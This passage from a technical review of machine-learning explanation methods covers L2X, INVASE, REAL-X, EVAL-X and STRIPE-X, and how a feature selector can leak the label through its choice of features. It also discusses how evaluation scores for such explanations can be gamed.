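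Chen and colleagues also tested L2X on four synthetic datasets where they knew which features determine the label. In one, the value of the first feature, called the *switch feature*, decides whether features 2 to 5 or features 6 to 9 matter. They trained a neural network on each dataset and checked how highly each method ranked the true features. L2X beat all the other methods on the switch dataset and on one other. This test compares explanations of the network with the features that determine the label in the data. The researchers assume from the network's error rate that it had learned to use those features.

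### The best surrogate outputs an average

The derivation of L2X does not establish what g learns in practice. Covert and colleagues answer this question for surrogates trained on random masks chosen independently of the input. The training loss is then a weighted sum with one term per mask, so a flexible enough surrogate can minimise each term separately.

Take one mask and all the inputs that share the kept values x_S. The surrogate receives the same thing for each of these inputs, so it has to give them all the same output. Its average cross-entropy loss over them is

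−Σ_y E[ f(y | X) | x_S ] log g(y | x_S)

The first factor is f's average probability for class y among these inputs. A sum of this form is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the best surrogate is

g*(y | x_S) = E[ f(y | X) | x_S ]

The same holds for squared error. In the two-feature example, this average is 0.82, which the surrogate outputs from x1. Its cross-entropy loss is 0.471, compared with 0.501 for a surrogate that copies f's usual 0.9.

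Self post-hoc training with exact conditional imputation explicitly computes the same average that the surrogate learns. The two regimes therefore have the same optimum, provided that the average is taken before the logarithm, as in LEX. The surrogate does not need a model of the feature distribution.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues developed both routes for Shapley values in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). They found that learning the average directly performed better and was more stable, while a generative model of the features was more flexible. *InstaSHAP* (2025) still trains masked surrogates to learn the average directly, with squared error or the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss.

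L2X does not meet the condition of the proof because its selector chooses masks based on the input. Its predictor instead learns f's average output over inputs that share both the kept values and the selector's choice of mask. That choice can carry information about the rest of the input, so much that the position of a single kept pixel can identify a digit.

The random masks must also cover the sizes that the selector will use. If each of 49 patches is kept independently with probability 0.5, only about one mask in 2.7 billion keeps exactly four. A surrogate trained on such masks would have to extrapolate to the four-patch masks in L2X's digit experiment. Covert and colleagues first draw the number of kept features uniformly and then choose which ones to keep, so one mask in 50 would keep exactly four patches.

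The surrogate needs to distinguish a missing value from a real zero. Frye and colleagues fill the gaps with a value that doesn't occur in the data. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) uses zeros but also gives the network the mask. Unlike the mask that INVASE's predictor receives, this one is random, so it cannot leak the answer. Covert and colleagues also added the mask for their census data and found that the surrogate matched the model better.

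Senetaire and colleagues warn that a surrogate with constant filling is hard to fit because the ideal function can be discontinuous. If 0 marks a missing measurement, for example, the surrogate should return f's ordinary output for a real measurement of 0.001 but an average for 0, and neural networks approximate such jumps poorly. Adding the mask as a separate input should help, since the network then doesn't have to infer from the value whether the measurement is missing.

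### When the selected features are the most informative ones

According to Covert and colleagues, L2X's selections can be read as the most informative features only if the model equals the true conditional distribution, f(y | x) = p(y | x), and the surrogate outputs p(y | x_S) for every selected set.

The model f needs to be accurate only if Y means the real outcome. When Y is instead drawn from the model, as in L2X, Covert and colleagues show that the loss measures the divergence between f's output on the full input and its average output given the kept features, whether or not f is accurate. A claim about the model therefore needs only a surrogate that outputs that average.

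The two readings can rank the features differently. In the two-feature example, x2 carries more information than x1 about f's response, but x1 carries more about the true label (0.693, compared with 0.368 for x2).

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports a similar gap in regression tasks, where simple surrogates closely reproduced a neural network's outputs but missed what made the network better than simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates predicted the real outcomes less accurately than linear models trained directly on the data. Close agreement with a model is therefore weak evidence that an explanation captures the structure of the data.

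### How the surrogate can differ from the model

The surrogate should output exactly f(x) when every feature is present, and f's average over the dataset when every feature is missing. A held-out set of inputs is enough to check both. L2X's predictor is likely to fail the first check because it trains only on inputs with at most k features.

A surrogate should be compared with the black box on probabilities, because outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same predicted class. The measured error also depends on the region tested. Burger trained a neural network on a two-dimensional dataset and fitted local surrogates around 50 points where the network gave the two classes almost equal probability. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood of each point, but 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 from the point. Only about 4% of the test points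 fall that close, so they barely affect the overall figure. Compared with a constant prediction, the surrogates reduced the error by an average of 74% overall but by only 26% near the point being explained.

Burger's surrogates were simple logistic models, and a neural surrogate trained on a whole dataset should be more accurate. But its average error can hide a poor fit in the same way, for example on a rare group of patients. It makes sense to measure its agreement with the black-box model separately for the cases people most want explained.

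**Errors on some subsets.** A surrogate can match f perfectly on full inputs and still make the selector choose the wrong feature. Suppose that, in the two-feature example, the surrogate outputs the correct 0.82 from x1 alone, but from x2 alone it gives the class equal to x2 a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.90. Keeping x2 then has a loss of 0.362, while keeping x1 has a loss of 0.350 when the features agree. The selector therefore switches to x1 on the 90% of inputs where they agree, although f never reads x1. Comparing predicted classes would not reveal the error, because the surrogate still always picks the same class as f from x2 alone.

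These masks have no known correct output to compare with. One possible check is to train a separate predictor on f's outputs for each of a few masks that the selector uses often. If a separate predictor has a clearly lower loss than the surrogate on held-out inputs, the surrogate is inaccurate for that mask. With few features, this is possible for every mask. Frye and colleagues used survey data with ten yes-or-no features to predict whether people had taken LSD, and trained a separate random forest on the labels for each of the 1,024 possible feature sets. The resulting importance scores agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single forest trained on all ten features.

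Even a perfect surrogate cannot show which of several correlated features the black-box model f uses. Frye and colleagues give the general argument. Suppose a person's sex can be calculated from the other features in a dataset. If we replace the recorded sex in a model with that calculation, the new model never uses the recorded sex but gives the same output for every real person. Any explanation that uses only realistic inputs will be the same for both models.

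They tested a less extreme version on census data. They trained a network to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The original and fine-tuned networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The Shapley value for sex fell to zero after fine-tuning when computed with marginal imputation, but was similar for both networks with conditional imputation.

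Frye and colleagues consider this a strength of conditional explanations, because a developer could otherwise hide a bias by rerouting it through other features. That is a good argument when the goal is to detect discrimination, but the same property is a weakness for an engineer who wants to know what will happen if a field is missing or corrupted. A surrogate trained on random masks also has this weakness.

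One can test whether f uses a feature by changing only that feature in real records and querying f again. In the two-feature example, changing x1 never changes the output. This method again introduces unrealistic inputs, and it can miss a feature if f also uses a second one that makes the first redundant.

### Does the explanation identify the model at all?

Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, raise two related doubts about L2X and similar methods. The mask may depend only on the input and have little to do with the model being explained. Different groups of features may also predict that model's output equally well, with nothing to show which group the model uses.

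MEED makes two main changes to L2X. The selector receives f's output as an additional input, and a second, adversarial predictor is trained to recover that output from the features left out. Training rewards the selector when the first predictor succeeds and the second fails. In terms of mutual information, the selector maximises I(X_S; Y) − I(X_rest; Y).

The researchers scored the selections with f on zero-filled inputs and, separately, with a new predictor trained on the same kind of input. The table shows the percentage of film reviews for which each predictor matched f's original prediction, given only the ten selected words and given only the other words.

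| Method | f, selected words | f, other words | New predictor, selected words | New predictor, other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 89.23 | 82.90 | 89.05 | 83.81 |
| MEED | 98.48 | 59.05 | 98.70 | 81.83 |
| MEED, selector without f's output | 92.47 | 54.28 | 91.99 | 79.82 |
| MEED, no adversary | 78.31 | 97.62 | 99.33 | 94.42 |

Without the adversary, the new predictor recovered almost every verdict from the ten selected words, but f itself recovered only 78.31% of them. When those words were removed, f still gave the same verdict 97.62% of the time, so they had little effect on its output. The selector had f's verdict as an input, so it could probably encode the verdict in its choice of words.

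With the adversary, removing the ten selected words changed f's prediction in about 41% of reviews, compared with 17% for L2X. This is good evidence that f depends on those words. But a predictor trained on the remaining words still matched f's prediction in 81.83% of reviews, only two percentage points less than for L2X. Most reviews evidently contain other words that indicate f's prediction, so the selected words may still be only one of several equally good groups of features.

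Giving f's output to the selector accounts for about six points of MEED's score in the first column. It may also make the task easier while making the explanations less informative. When f narrowly classifies a mixed review as positive, a selector given that output can pick out only the praise. The ten words then lead f and human readers to the same classification, but don't show how close the decision was. In the human test, Tencent employees agreed with f on 92.98% of reviews using MEED's words and 83.49% using L2X's.

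The choice of scoring model matters even more on images. For images of two similar types of clothing, Liang and colleagues kept only the 64 pixels with the largest gradients. Given these pixels, f matched its original prediction 58.60% of the time, and a new predictor matched that prediction 93.70% of the time. The first score is lowered because f was not trained on images with the remaining pixels set to zero, while the second can be raised by information in the shape of the mask. Reporting both scores at least lets readers see when they disagree.

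Liang and colleagues randomised the model and compared the new masks with the old ones to show that the masks depend on the model. The correlation was only about 9%, which rules out a selector that ignores the model entirely. However, randomising a model also changes its outputs, which the selector trains on and receives as input, so the masks would change even if they reflected nothing about how the model produces those outputs. Two models with the same outputs on the training inputs would pose exactly the same training problem for MEED and for any other surrogate method that queries the model only on those inputs.

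The adversary does not remove this limit. The earlier classifier, which uses three noisy copies of x1 but not x1 itself, is a counterexample. For an input where all four features equal 1, the expected log-probability of the classifier's output is −0.3501 given x1 and −0.3593 given one copy, so a selector with an ideal surrogate keeps x1. MEED's objective subtracts the expected log-probability given the features left out, which is −0.3251 if the selector keeps x1 and −0.3285 if it keeps a copy. The objective is therefore −0.0250 for x1 and −0.0308 for a copy. The adversary narrows the gap from 0.0092 to 0.0058, but the selector still keeps x1, which the classifier does not use.

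## How the choice of features can carry the answer

A surrogate trained together with its selector can learn to recognise the answer from which features the selector kept, regardless of their values. The predictor in free in-situ training has the same weakness. In an invented example of this leakage through the mask, the selector keeps "beer" in positive reviews and "the" in negative ones, but actual training often rewards such codes too.

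The sparsity penalty is one reason a selector may encode the label in its choice of features. In the two-feature example, the label equals x1, so a selector that explains the label correctly keeps x1 for every input, and the predictor copies its value. Suppose the selector instead keeps x1 when the label is 1 and nothing when the label is 0. The predictor can then predict every label correctly without using the value of x1, by answering 1 when it receives a feature and 0 when it receives none. Because the two classes are equally common, this code keeps half a feature per input on average, compared with one when x1 is always kept. Its average penalty is therefore lower for every positive λ. With λ = 0.1, it is 0.05 per input instead of 0.1.

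The predictor would do just as well if the selector kept x2 or a patient's record number for class 1 instead of x1. Fixing the number of features removes the benefit of keeping fewer, but the selector can still encode the class in its choice of features. A selector that must keep exactly one of 784 pixels can assign a different pixel to each digit, and training strongly favors this because a single pixel's value gives little information about the digit.

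### How few features a code needs

Jethani and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, a selector trained jointly with a predictor keeps at most one feature of any input. This holds when the label is a deterministic function of the input, there are no more classes than features, and the penalty rises with every extra feature.

The proof relies on counting masks. With D features, D masks keep exactly one feature and one mask keeps none, so there are enough masks to give every class its own. The selector works out the class from the full input and outputs the mask for that class, and the predictor looks up the class from the mask. Their predictions are perfect, so keeping more features would only increase the penalty. Only one class can use the empty mask, so giving it to the most common class keeps the fewest features on average. With ten equally common classes, that average is 0.9 features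 per input.

The lemma assumes that the networks are flexible enough to compute and decode the class, and that training reaches the optimum. It also assumes a filler value that never occurs in the data, as Jethani and colleagues recommend. The drawback is that such a filler lets the predictor recover the mask without error.

Another of their lemmas covers labels that the input does not fully determine. Each mask can stand for a list of class probabilities, so the selector can also encode how uncertain the answer is. In a task with two classes, 101 masks are enough to give the probability to the nearest percentage point. An image of 784 pixels has 785 masks that keep at most one pixel, which is more than enough, and 307,721 that keep at most two.

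### Why switch features disappear

A code can also form when the selector keeps relevant features. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. If a patient's level of troponin, a protein that indicates heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the most useful next test. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could keep the heart scan for some patients and the X-ray for others, and the predictor could infer the troponin result from which image it receives. Troponin is the switch feature, and it would not appear in any explanation.

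The paper's lemma on switch features applies when a decision tree generates the label. The tree branches on some features, and each leaf computes the label's probability from a different set of features, though the sets may overlap. In one of the paper's examples, the sign of feature 11 determines whether features 1 to 8 or features 4 to 10 matter. According to the lemma, the best solution leaves out features that appear only in the branching.

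The proof compares a selector that keeps every feature on the path through the tree with one that keeps only the features at the leaf. The set of features kept by the second selector identifies the leaf, so the predictor can do equally well with either selector. The second has the higher objective because it keeps fewer features.

Keeping the whole path is therefore not optimal. The optimal selector may still keep a switch feature, though, because a code can use any feature as a symbol, including the switch.

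Ellinson and colleagues prove a related result under weaker conditions. They consider a case where, once the other features are known, the label depends only on which part of its range a feature's value falls in. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20 °C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea otherwise. It always matters whether the temperature is below 20 °C, but not what the exact temperature is.

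The construction of the code starts from the best honest selector and predictor. The selector is then changed to drop the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor to treat a missing temperature as "20 °C or more". The predictions stay the same, but the explanation for each warm day needs one fewer feature. The same change works for cold days, so the code can use whichever are more common. Therefore, some selector and predictor have a lower loss than the honest pair and omit the switch feature as often as its most common part occurs. If 70% of days are warm, a lower loss is possible with the temperature missing from 70% of explanations.

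This result also covers numerical targets, any number of classes, and trees whose leaves use the same features. It requires a fixed filler and a λ small enough that an honest selection would always keep the switch feature. Ellinson and colleagues stress that the result shows only that such a code exists. Training may fail to find it, and other codes may miss the switch feature even more often.

### What jointly trained explainers do in practice

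Jethani and colleagues trained L2X and INVASE on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They also built BASE-X, a jointly trained method that uses the same optimisation as their own REAL-X. For each method, they chose the sparsest setting with accuracy within 5% of the 97.8% achieved by a model given full images. They then gave the selected pixels to an independent evaluator, which was trained on randomly masked images and so could not have learned any selector's code.

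| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

The L2X result is clear evidence of a code. L2X's own predictor recognised 96% of the digits from the selected pixel, but the evaluator's accuracy with the same pixel was close to the 10% expected from guessing. BASE-X also seems to use a code, because it marks some digits, such as 1 and 7, by keeping a few pixels or none.

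INVASE's drop is harder to interpret. Jethani and colleagues report that it selected much the same pixels for every digit, which they attribute to poor optimisation with so many features. A mask that hardly varies can't carry much information about the digit, so part of the drop may come from the evaluator. The evaluator was trained on masks that keep each pixel with probability 0.5, nearly all of which keep between 350 and 434 of the 784 pixels. If INVASE kept far fewer, the evaluator had to extrapolate.

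The same pattern appeared on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. L2X's own predictor was 75.0% accurate, close to the 78.0% of a model given full images, but the evaluator was only 54.0% accurate on the same selections. The evaluator was 52.3% accurate on INVASE's selections and 51.7% on BASE-X's. The two classes were almost equally common and the test set had 300 images, so the evaluator's results are hardly distinguishable from guessing.

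Tests on synthetic data directly measure how often a method selects a switch feature. Both research groups used three datasets with eleven normally distributed features, where the sign of the eleventh controls which of the others determine the label. The eleventh feature is relevant to every input, so a perfect explainer would always select it. The table shows how often each method did so in Jethani and colleagues' experiments.

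| Dataset | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.3% | 41.1% | 35.0% |
| Second | 31.2% | 47.2% | 24.5% |
| Third | 61.5% | 37.6% | 27.2% |

In 2026, Ellinson and colleagues ran each method 20 times on each of the same three datasets. INVASE found the switch feature in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. By the corollary, a code can miss the switch feature 50% of the time, because the feature is equally likely to be positive or negative.

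INVASE's result fits this well because the switch feature was almost the only one it missed. It found between 83% and 90% of the relevant features. When Ellinson and colleagues added the missing switch features by hand, the share rose to at least 99.8% on every dataset.

L2X's 58% is much weaker evidence of leakage. L2X had to select five of the eleven features, so random choices would include the switch 45% of the time. On the first dataset, it found 44% of the relevant features and 65% of its selections were wrong, close to the 45% and 64% expected from random selection. L2X had apparently learned very little from the 10,000 training examples. With a million examples, it found 83% of the relevant features on that dataset.

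The near match between INVASE and the corollary also depends on the data. When Ellinson and colleagues gave the features a correlation of 0.1, INVASE selected the switch in only 5.9% of cases, compared with 84.4% at a correlation of 0.9. These figures come from single runs, so some of the variation is noise. But a rate of 5.9% is possible in theory, because the three datasets use different features in each branch. The kept features alone can identify the branch, so the selector can drop the switch for every input.

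### Which training regimes are exposed

This kind of leakage depends on whether the predictor learns from the selector's masks, not on whether the target is a label or a model's output. Free in-situ training and surrogate post-hoc training are both exposed to it when the selector and predictor are trained jointly.

The two-feature example shows this for a surrogate. The black box f uses only x2, so a selection faithful to f keeps x2 for every input, with a loss of 0.325 plus λ. A selector that keeps a feature only when x2 is 1 lets the surrogate reproduce f's output equally well, with a lower loss of 0.325 plus λ/2. The explanation is again empty for half the inputs, although f always uses x2.

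The first lemma requires the label to be a deterministic function of the input. Real labels are often noisy, but a classifier's top predicted class always meets this condition. The lemma can therefore fit post-hoc training even better when the surrogate trains on predicted classes.

A classifier that stays fixed cannot learn the selector's code. Suppose f is the predictor in the example and conditional imputation fills in the missing features. Without any features, f gives each class a probability of 0.5 on average, for a loss of 0.693. Dropping x2 therefore increases the loss by 0.368, so the selector drops it only if λ is larger than 0.368. It then drops x2 for both classes, so the mask carries no information. With zeros as the filler, however, f treats a missing x2 as a measured 0. The selector can then drop x2 whenever it is 0 without changing f's output, which produces the same half-empty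 explanations as the code. A fixed classifier can also respond to the shape of a mask, but neither effect requires a code learned jointly by the two networks.

A new predictor can be trained without this problem if it learns only from random masks, as in REAL-X, because it is never trained on the selector's choices. The risk also extends beyond feature selection. Jethani and colleagues point out that a network trained to output a small linear model for each input, as a fast substitute for LIME, could encode the answer in the coefficients.

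Chen and colleagues' post-hoc accuracy gives some protection against explainers that encode the answer in their choice of features, because the original classifier has not learned to read that code. L2X's high score on film reviews therefore suggests that its ten words carried real evidence. This is compatible with the results for digits, where L2X needed a code because one pixel contains far less information than ten words.

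### EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on random masks

The independent evaluator in the digit experiment is EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to detect leakage. It is a predictor q that trains to maximise

E[ log q(y | x̃) ]

where each entry of the mask is a separate coin toss with probability 0.5, and a fixed value outside the data fills the gaps. Each training step takes a batch of examples, draws a new random mask for each and adjusts q. The selector plays no part in this. After training, q receives the features that the selector chose, and its accuracy is the score. If the explainer's own predictor is much more accurate than EVAL-X on the same features, the selector is probably leaking.

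Training the evaluator q on random masks works because a random mask contains no information about the input. As with Covert and colleagues' surrogates, the best q outputs the true p(y | kept features), so a perfect evaluator uses only the values of the kept features. If the explanations being evaluated are of a model rather than of the data, y has to come from that model.

With few features, the evaluator can be checked directly. Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible sets of the eleven synthetic features and compared the results with EVAL-X's. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. EVAL-X's estimates were always slightly too low, by at most 0.027. The methods ranked the same under both approaches except on the first dataset, where L2X scored marginally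 higher than INVASE with EVAL-X but lower with the separate models.

EVAL-X is less useful for choosing the settings of a jointly trained method. The better such a method optimises its objective, the more it can leak, so the run with the best EVAL-X score may be one that trained badly. Jethani and colleagues, who introduced EVAL-X, make this point.

### Why retraining can miss the code

EVAL-X differs from ROAR ("remove and retrain"), an older test by Hooker and colleagues that retrains a model on masked inputs so that they are no longer outside its training distribution. If the masks come from a leaking selector, the retrained model can learn the selector's code just as the original predictor did. In the digit example, a new network trained on L2X's single pixels could also learn which pixel stands for which digit, and the explanations would score highly.

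ROAR can also work in the opposite direction, by removing the selected features and testing how well a retrained model predicts from the rest. The worse the model predicts, the better the explanation scores. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, prove that a leaking explanation can get the best possible score from this version of ROAR. They prove the same for FRESH, which they describe as deleting the selected features instead of masking them.

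Their counterexample has three features, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c is 0, the label equals b with probability 0.9. The leaking explanation keeps a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never keeps c. When c is 1, b and c remain, and neither helps to predict the label. When c is 0, a and c remain, and neither helps either. Under ROAR, the explanation therefore appears to contain everything relevant, although the reader never learns why a matters for one input and b for another.

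### A definition of leakage

Researchers had described leakage by example until Puli and colleagues gave it a general definition. Let v be a set of features, x_v their values and E_v an indicator that equals 1 when the selector chooses exactly the set v. An explanation leaks if, with positive probability, it shows a set v and values x_v for which the label and E_v are dependent given x_v. In other words, someone who already knows the values learns more about the label from the fact that the selector chose them:

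p(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ p(y | x_v)

The choice of features can leak the answer only if the kept values don't determine the selection on their own and the selection adds information about the label. An explanation that always shows the same features can't leak, because the selection never varies. An explanation that chooses between two features by coin toss doesn't leak either, because the toss is independent of the label.

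The paper illustrates the definition with a selector that shows a patient's height when the full record suggests pneumonia and the patient's hair colour when it suggests a cold. Neither value helps to tell the illnesses apart, but a reader who knows this pattern can infer the diagnosis from which feature is shown. Leakage can also involve words that carry real evidence. In a review that calls the day terrible and the film "not great", a selector might show only "terrible" because that word suggests a negative verdict more strongly. The selector has then used "not great" to decide on the verdict but shown a word that describes the day.

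This definition applies to the explanation, not the predictor, so an explanation can leak even if no predictor has learned to use the mask. In the three-feature example, the inputs (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) differ only in c. The explanation shows b = 1 for the first and a = 0 for the second, and the likely label changes from 1 to 0. A reader cannot tell from the explanation why it changed, because it never shows c.

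Puli and colleagues also applied the definition to explanations from Llama 3, a language model from 2024. They wrote short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and one for a film. In the second sentence of each review, they either left the adjectives as they were or told the reader to swap them. They then asked the model for the sentiment and for all the words it had relied on. For more than 70% of the reviews, the model listed the adjective that described the film but omitted the second sentence, which was the switch feature that determined which adjective that was.

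### What EVAL-X can and cannot rank

Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for a score. A *weak detector* never gives its best possible score to a leaking explanation. A *strong detector* ranks every explanation that doesn't leak above every one that does. ROAR and FRESH fail both standards. EVAL-X meets the first but not the second.

The proof that EVAL-X is a weak detector starts from the highest possible EVAL-X score, which an explanation gets by showing every feature. An explanation with fewer features can match this score only if p(y | x_v) equals p(y | x) for practically all inputs. The kept values then contain everything about the label that can be learned from the input, so knowing which features were selected adds no further information.

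But explanations usually have to be short, and a short one may not be able to reach the highest score. In the three-feature example, an honest explanation needs two features, the switch and whichever of a and b it points to. The table compares this explanation with three that each show only one feature. Higher is better in every column. The ROAR column gives the loss of a model that predicts the label from the features the explanation leaves out.

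| Explanation | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, with a or b as c dictates | 0.693 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| a or b as c dictates, without c (leaks) | 0.693 | −0.441 | −2.476 |
| Always a | 0.509 | −0.611 | −0.611 |
| Always c | 0.509 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

ROAR can't separate the leaking explanation from the non-leaking one. EVAL-X can, because its evaluator has no information about c when it receives only a, so it assigns a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9 to the class equal to a. But among explanations with one feature, EVAL-X still ranks the leaking one first. Training an explainer to do well on EVAL-X with a one-feature limit would therefore encourage leakage. Puli and colleagues found that even REAL-X mostly produced the leaking explanation when limited to one feature.

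Whether this is a fault of EVAL-X depends on what the score is used for. EVAL-X measures how useful the shown values are, and the leaking explanation does show the single most useful value for each input. A reader who wants to know everything that influenced the selection needs a different score.

### STRIPE-X

Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for leakage from the EVAL-X score:

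STRIPE-X = E[ log p(y | x_v) ] − α E[ I(E_v; y | x_v) ]

The second expectation is the average mutual information between the selection and the label, given the kept values. It is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't leak. For the leaking explanation in the table, it is about 0.102, which gives a penalty of 2.035 when multiplied by the researchers' usual weight of α = 20.

The mutual information can be estimated by training a classifier to predict, from the kept values, the probability that the selector would choose this set of features. The classifier makes one prediction with the label and one without. If the label changes the prediction, the selection and the label share information that the kept values do not contain. The estimate is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions.

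STRIPE-X also has a natural threshold of −H(y), the score for predicting the label from its overall frequency alone. Any explanation that scores lower must be leaking. With two equally common classes, the threshold is −0.693. Llama 3's explanations scored −2.78.

The researchers tested the scores on images made of four patches, two with a colour and two with a photo of a cat or a dog. The colour decides which photo determines the label. An explanation that leaked the answer by showing the correct photo without the colour scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, better than the −0.61 for one that always showed the same photo. STRIPE-X reversed the order, with −0.87 for the leaking explanation and −0.61 for the constant one. An explanation that indicated the class only by the position of the patch scored −5.95.

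The explanation that showed both the colour and the correct photo scored −0.34 on EVAL-X and −0.38 on STRIPE-X. It doesn't leak, so the difference of 0.04 is estimation error multiplied by α, and a larger α would increase it.

A smaller α would let more leaks through. Puli and colleagues prove that, for any leaking explanation and any that doesn't leak, a large enough α ranks the non-leaking one higher. In the three-feature example, any α above about 2.5 lowers the leaking explanation's score below −0.693. But the α required depends on the explanation, and it is very large for one that leaks very little. With α = 20, a mutual information of 0.001 adds a penalty of only 0.02, so no single α guarantees the right order for all explanations.

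The strong standard is debatable because it requires ranking a useless explanation that never varies, such as always showing the patient's hair colour, above a very informative one that leaks slightly. STRIPE-X is therefore better suited to flagging leaks than to choosing the most helpful explanation.

### Gaming the scores

Scores can also mislead when someone optimises for them. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) begins with two measures from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. *Sufficiency*, in the paper's sign convention, is the classifier's confidence in its prediction from the selected words alone, minus its confidence from the full text. *Comprehensiveness* is its confidence from the full text, minus its confidence when the selected words are removed. The two add up to at most 1.

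Researchers placed a second network in front of the classifier to detect whether an input was a full text, an explanation or a text with the explanation removed. Full texts went to the classifier as usual. The system reported a confidence in the predicted class of 1 for explanations and 0 for texts with the explanation removed. The predictions and explanations for real reviews did not change, but on film reviews the sum of the two measures rose from 0.37 to 0.82 for LIME. For randomly chosen words, it rose from −0.05 to 0.77, far above LIME's original score.

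EVAL-X resists this trick because it uses its own evaluator instead of the classifier under test, so Hsia and colleagues chose the words differently. They took the class the classifier predicted for a film review and selected the words from the review that most favored that class, measured by how much more often they occurred in one class than in the other in the training data. The classifier was right 92.5% of the time. They counted a drop of more than 10% under EVAL-X as a sign of leakage.

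| Words or word parts shown | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

With ten or more words, the explanations passed the test, even though the method took only the verdict from the classifier. This only partly undermines EVAL-X, because a word that is much more common in positive reviews is real evidence for a positive verdict, and EVAL-X is right to count it. But in a mixed review, the method shows only the words that agree with the verdict, so the selection still leaks the verdict. The test also can't show whether the classifier relied on those words, because EVAL-X never runs the classifier.

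Hsia and colleagues' other method exploits the evaluator directly. Someone who has the evaluator's weights can search a review for a single word that makes it output the desired class, and the explanation gets a perfect score whenever such a word exists. To do this without the weights, the researchers trained four evaluators of their own on the same data and chose the words by majority vote. The real evaluator was then right 84.0% of the time when given one word, 80.0% with ten and 91.0% with a hundred.

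Puli and colleagues describe an extreme case of the same problem. The label is 1 if two coin tosses differ, and the input also contains two noise features. Suppose a badly trained evaluator always answers 1 when it receives only the first noise feature and 0 when it receives only the second. A selector that works out the label from the coins and keeps the matching noise feature then gets a perfect score without showing the evaluator either coin. The proof that EVAL-X is a weak detector does not rule this out, because it assumes an evaluator that outputs the true probabilities.

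## Training methods that stop the mask from carrying the answer

A mask can carry the answer from the selector to the predictor only if the selector can predict the answer, the predictor learns what each mask means, and the values that replace unselected features reveal which features are missing. Four published methods each target one of these conditions. SUWR hides the unselected features from the selector, REAL-X never trains its predictor on the selector's masks, and LEX and Hide&Seek replace the unselected features with random values.

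### REAL-X: a predictor that learns from random masks

In REAL-X, by Jethani and colleagues, each network has its own objective. The predictor q maximises

E[ log q(y | x with only r kept) ]

where every entry of the mask r is a fair coin toss, as in EVAL-X. The selector maximises the usual

E[ log q(y | x with only z kept) − λ R(z) ]

where z is the selector's own mask. Each training step goes as follows:

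1. Take a batch of examples with their labels.
2. For each example, toss the coins for r and draw z from the selector.
3. Update the predictor on the inputs masked with r.
4. Update the selector, using REBAR gradients, on the predictor's output for the inputs masked with z.

The fourth step does not update the predictor's weights, so the predictor never learns to associate the selector's masks with classes. In the two-feature example, keeping x1 only for class 1 no longer works as a code for the class. REAL-X's predictor was trained on empty masks equally often with both classes, so given an empty mask it outputs 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. Dropping x1 lowers the selection penalty by only λ, so the selector keeps x1 for any reasonable λ.

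On the handwritten digits, REAL-X's own predictor reached 93.8% accuracy, and the independent evaluator reached 86.7% on the same pixels. On pixels selected by the best jointly trained method, the evaluator reached 56.9%. The seven-point gap between REAL-X's predictor and the evaluator is a little surprising, since both have the same objective. The selector probably finds masks that suit the errors of the predictor it trains against, and the evaluator makes different errors.

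The shared objective also gives REAL-X an advantage in this test. But on the synthetic data, Jethani and colleagues also scored the methods with their separate models for each feature set, and REAL-X still came first on all three datasets. It selected the switch feature for every input, while the other methods did so for between 24% and 62% of inputs. It also selected more irrelevant features. On the first dataset, 10.7% of its selections were wrong, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. The researchers attribute this higher rate to requiring the predictor to work with random selections.

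For the chest X-rays, two radiologists compared the selections on 50 test images and ranked the methods, with ties allowed, by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. REAL-X tended to mark the edges of the heart, which doctors use to measure its width. The ranking is good evidence that the regions are useful to a doctor, but a radiologist can't see whether the predictor relied on them. A method that keeps more of the image also has an advantage in this ranking.

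REAL-X's main weakness is that one network must predict well from every subset of features. A digit's 784 pixels have about 10²³⁶ subsets, and random masks that keep each pixel with probability one half are almost never as sparse as most explanations. Ellinson and colleagues found that REAL-X's predictions deteriorated quickly as they raised λ, and they suspect that its predictor handles very sparse masks badly.

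A different distribution of random masks should help. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) describes a masked predictor trained by drawing a masking rate between 0 and 1 for each example and then hiding each feature with that probability. Training also hides every feature in 5% of cases and none in 15%. With 100 features, about one mask in 25 then keeps between one and five of them. If each feature were instead hidden with probability 1/2, a mask that sparse would come up about once in 10²² draws.

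### LEX: filling the gaps with plausible values

Replacing the removed features with a fixed value such as zero lets the predictor infer the mask from its input. Senetaire and colleagues instead replace them with random values that fit the kept features, so the input looks complete.

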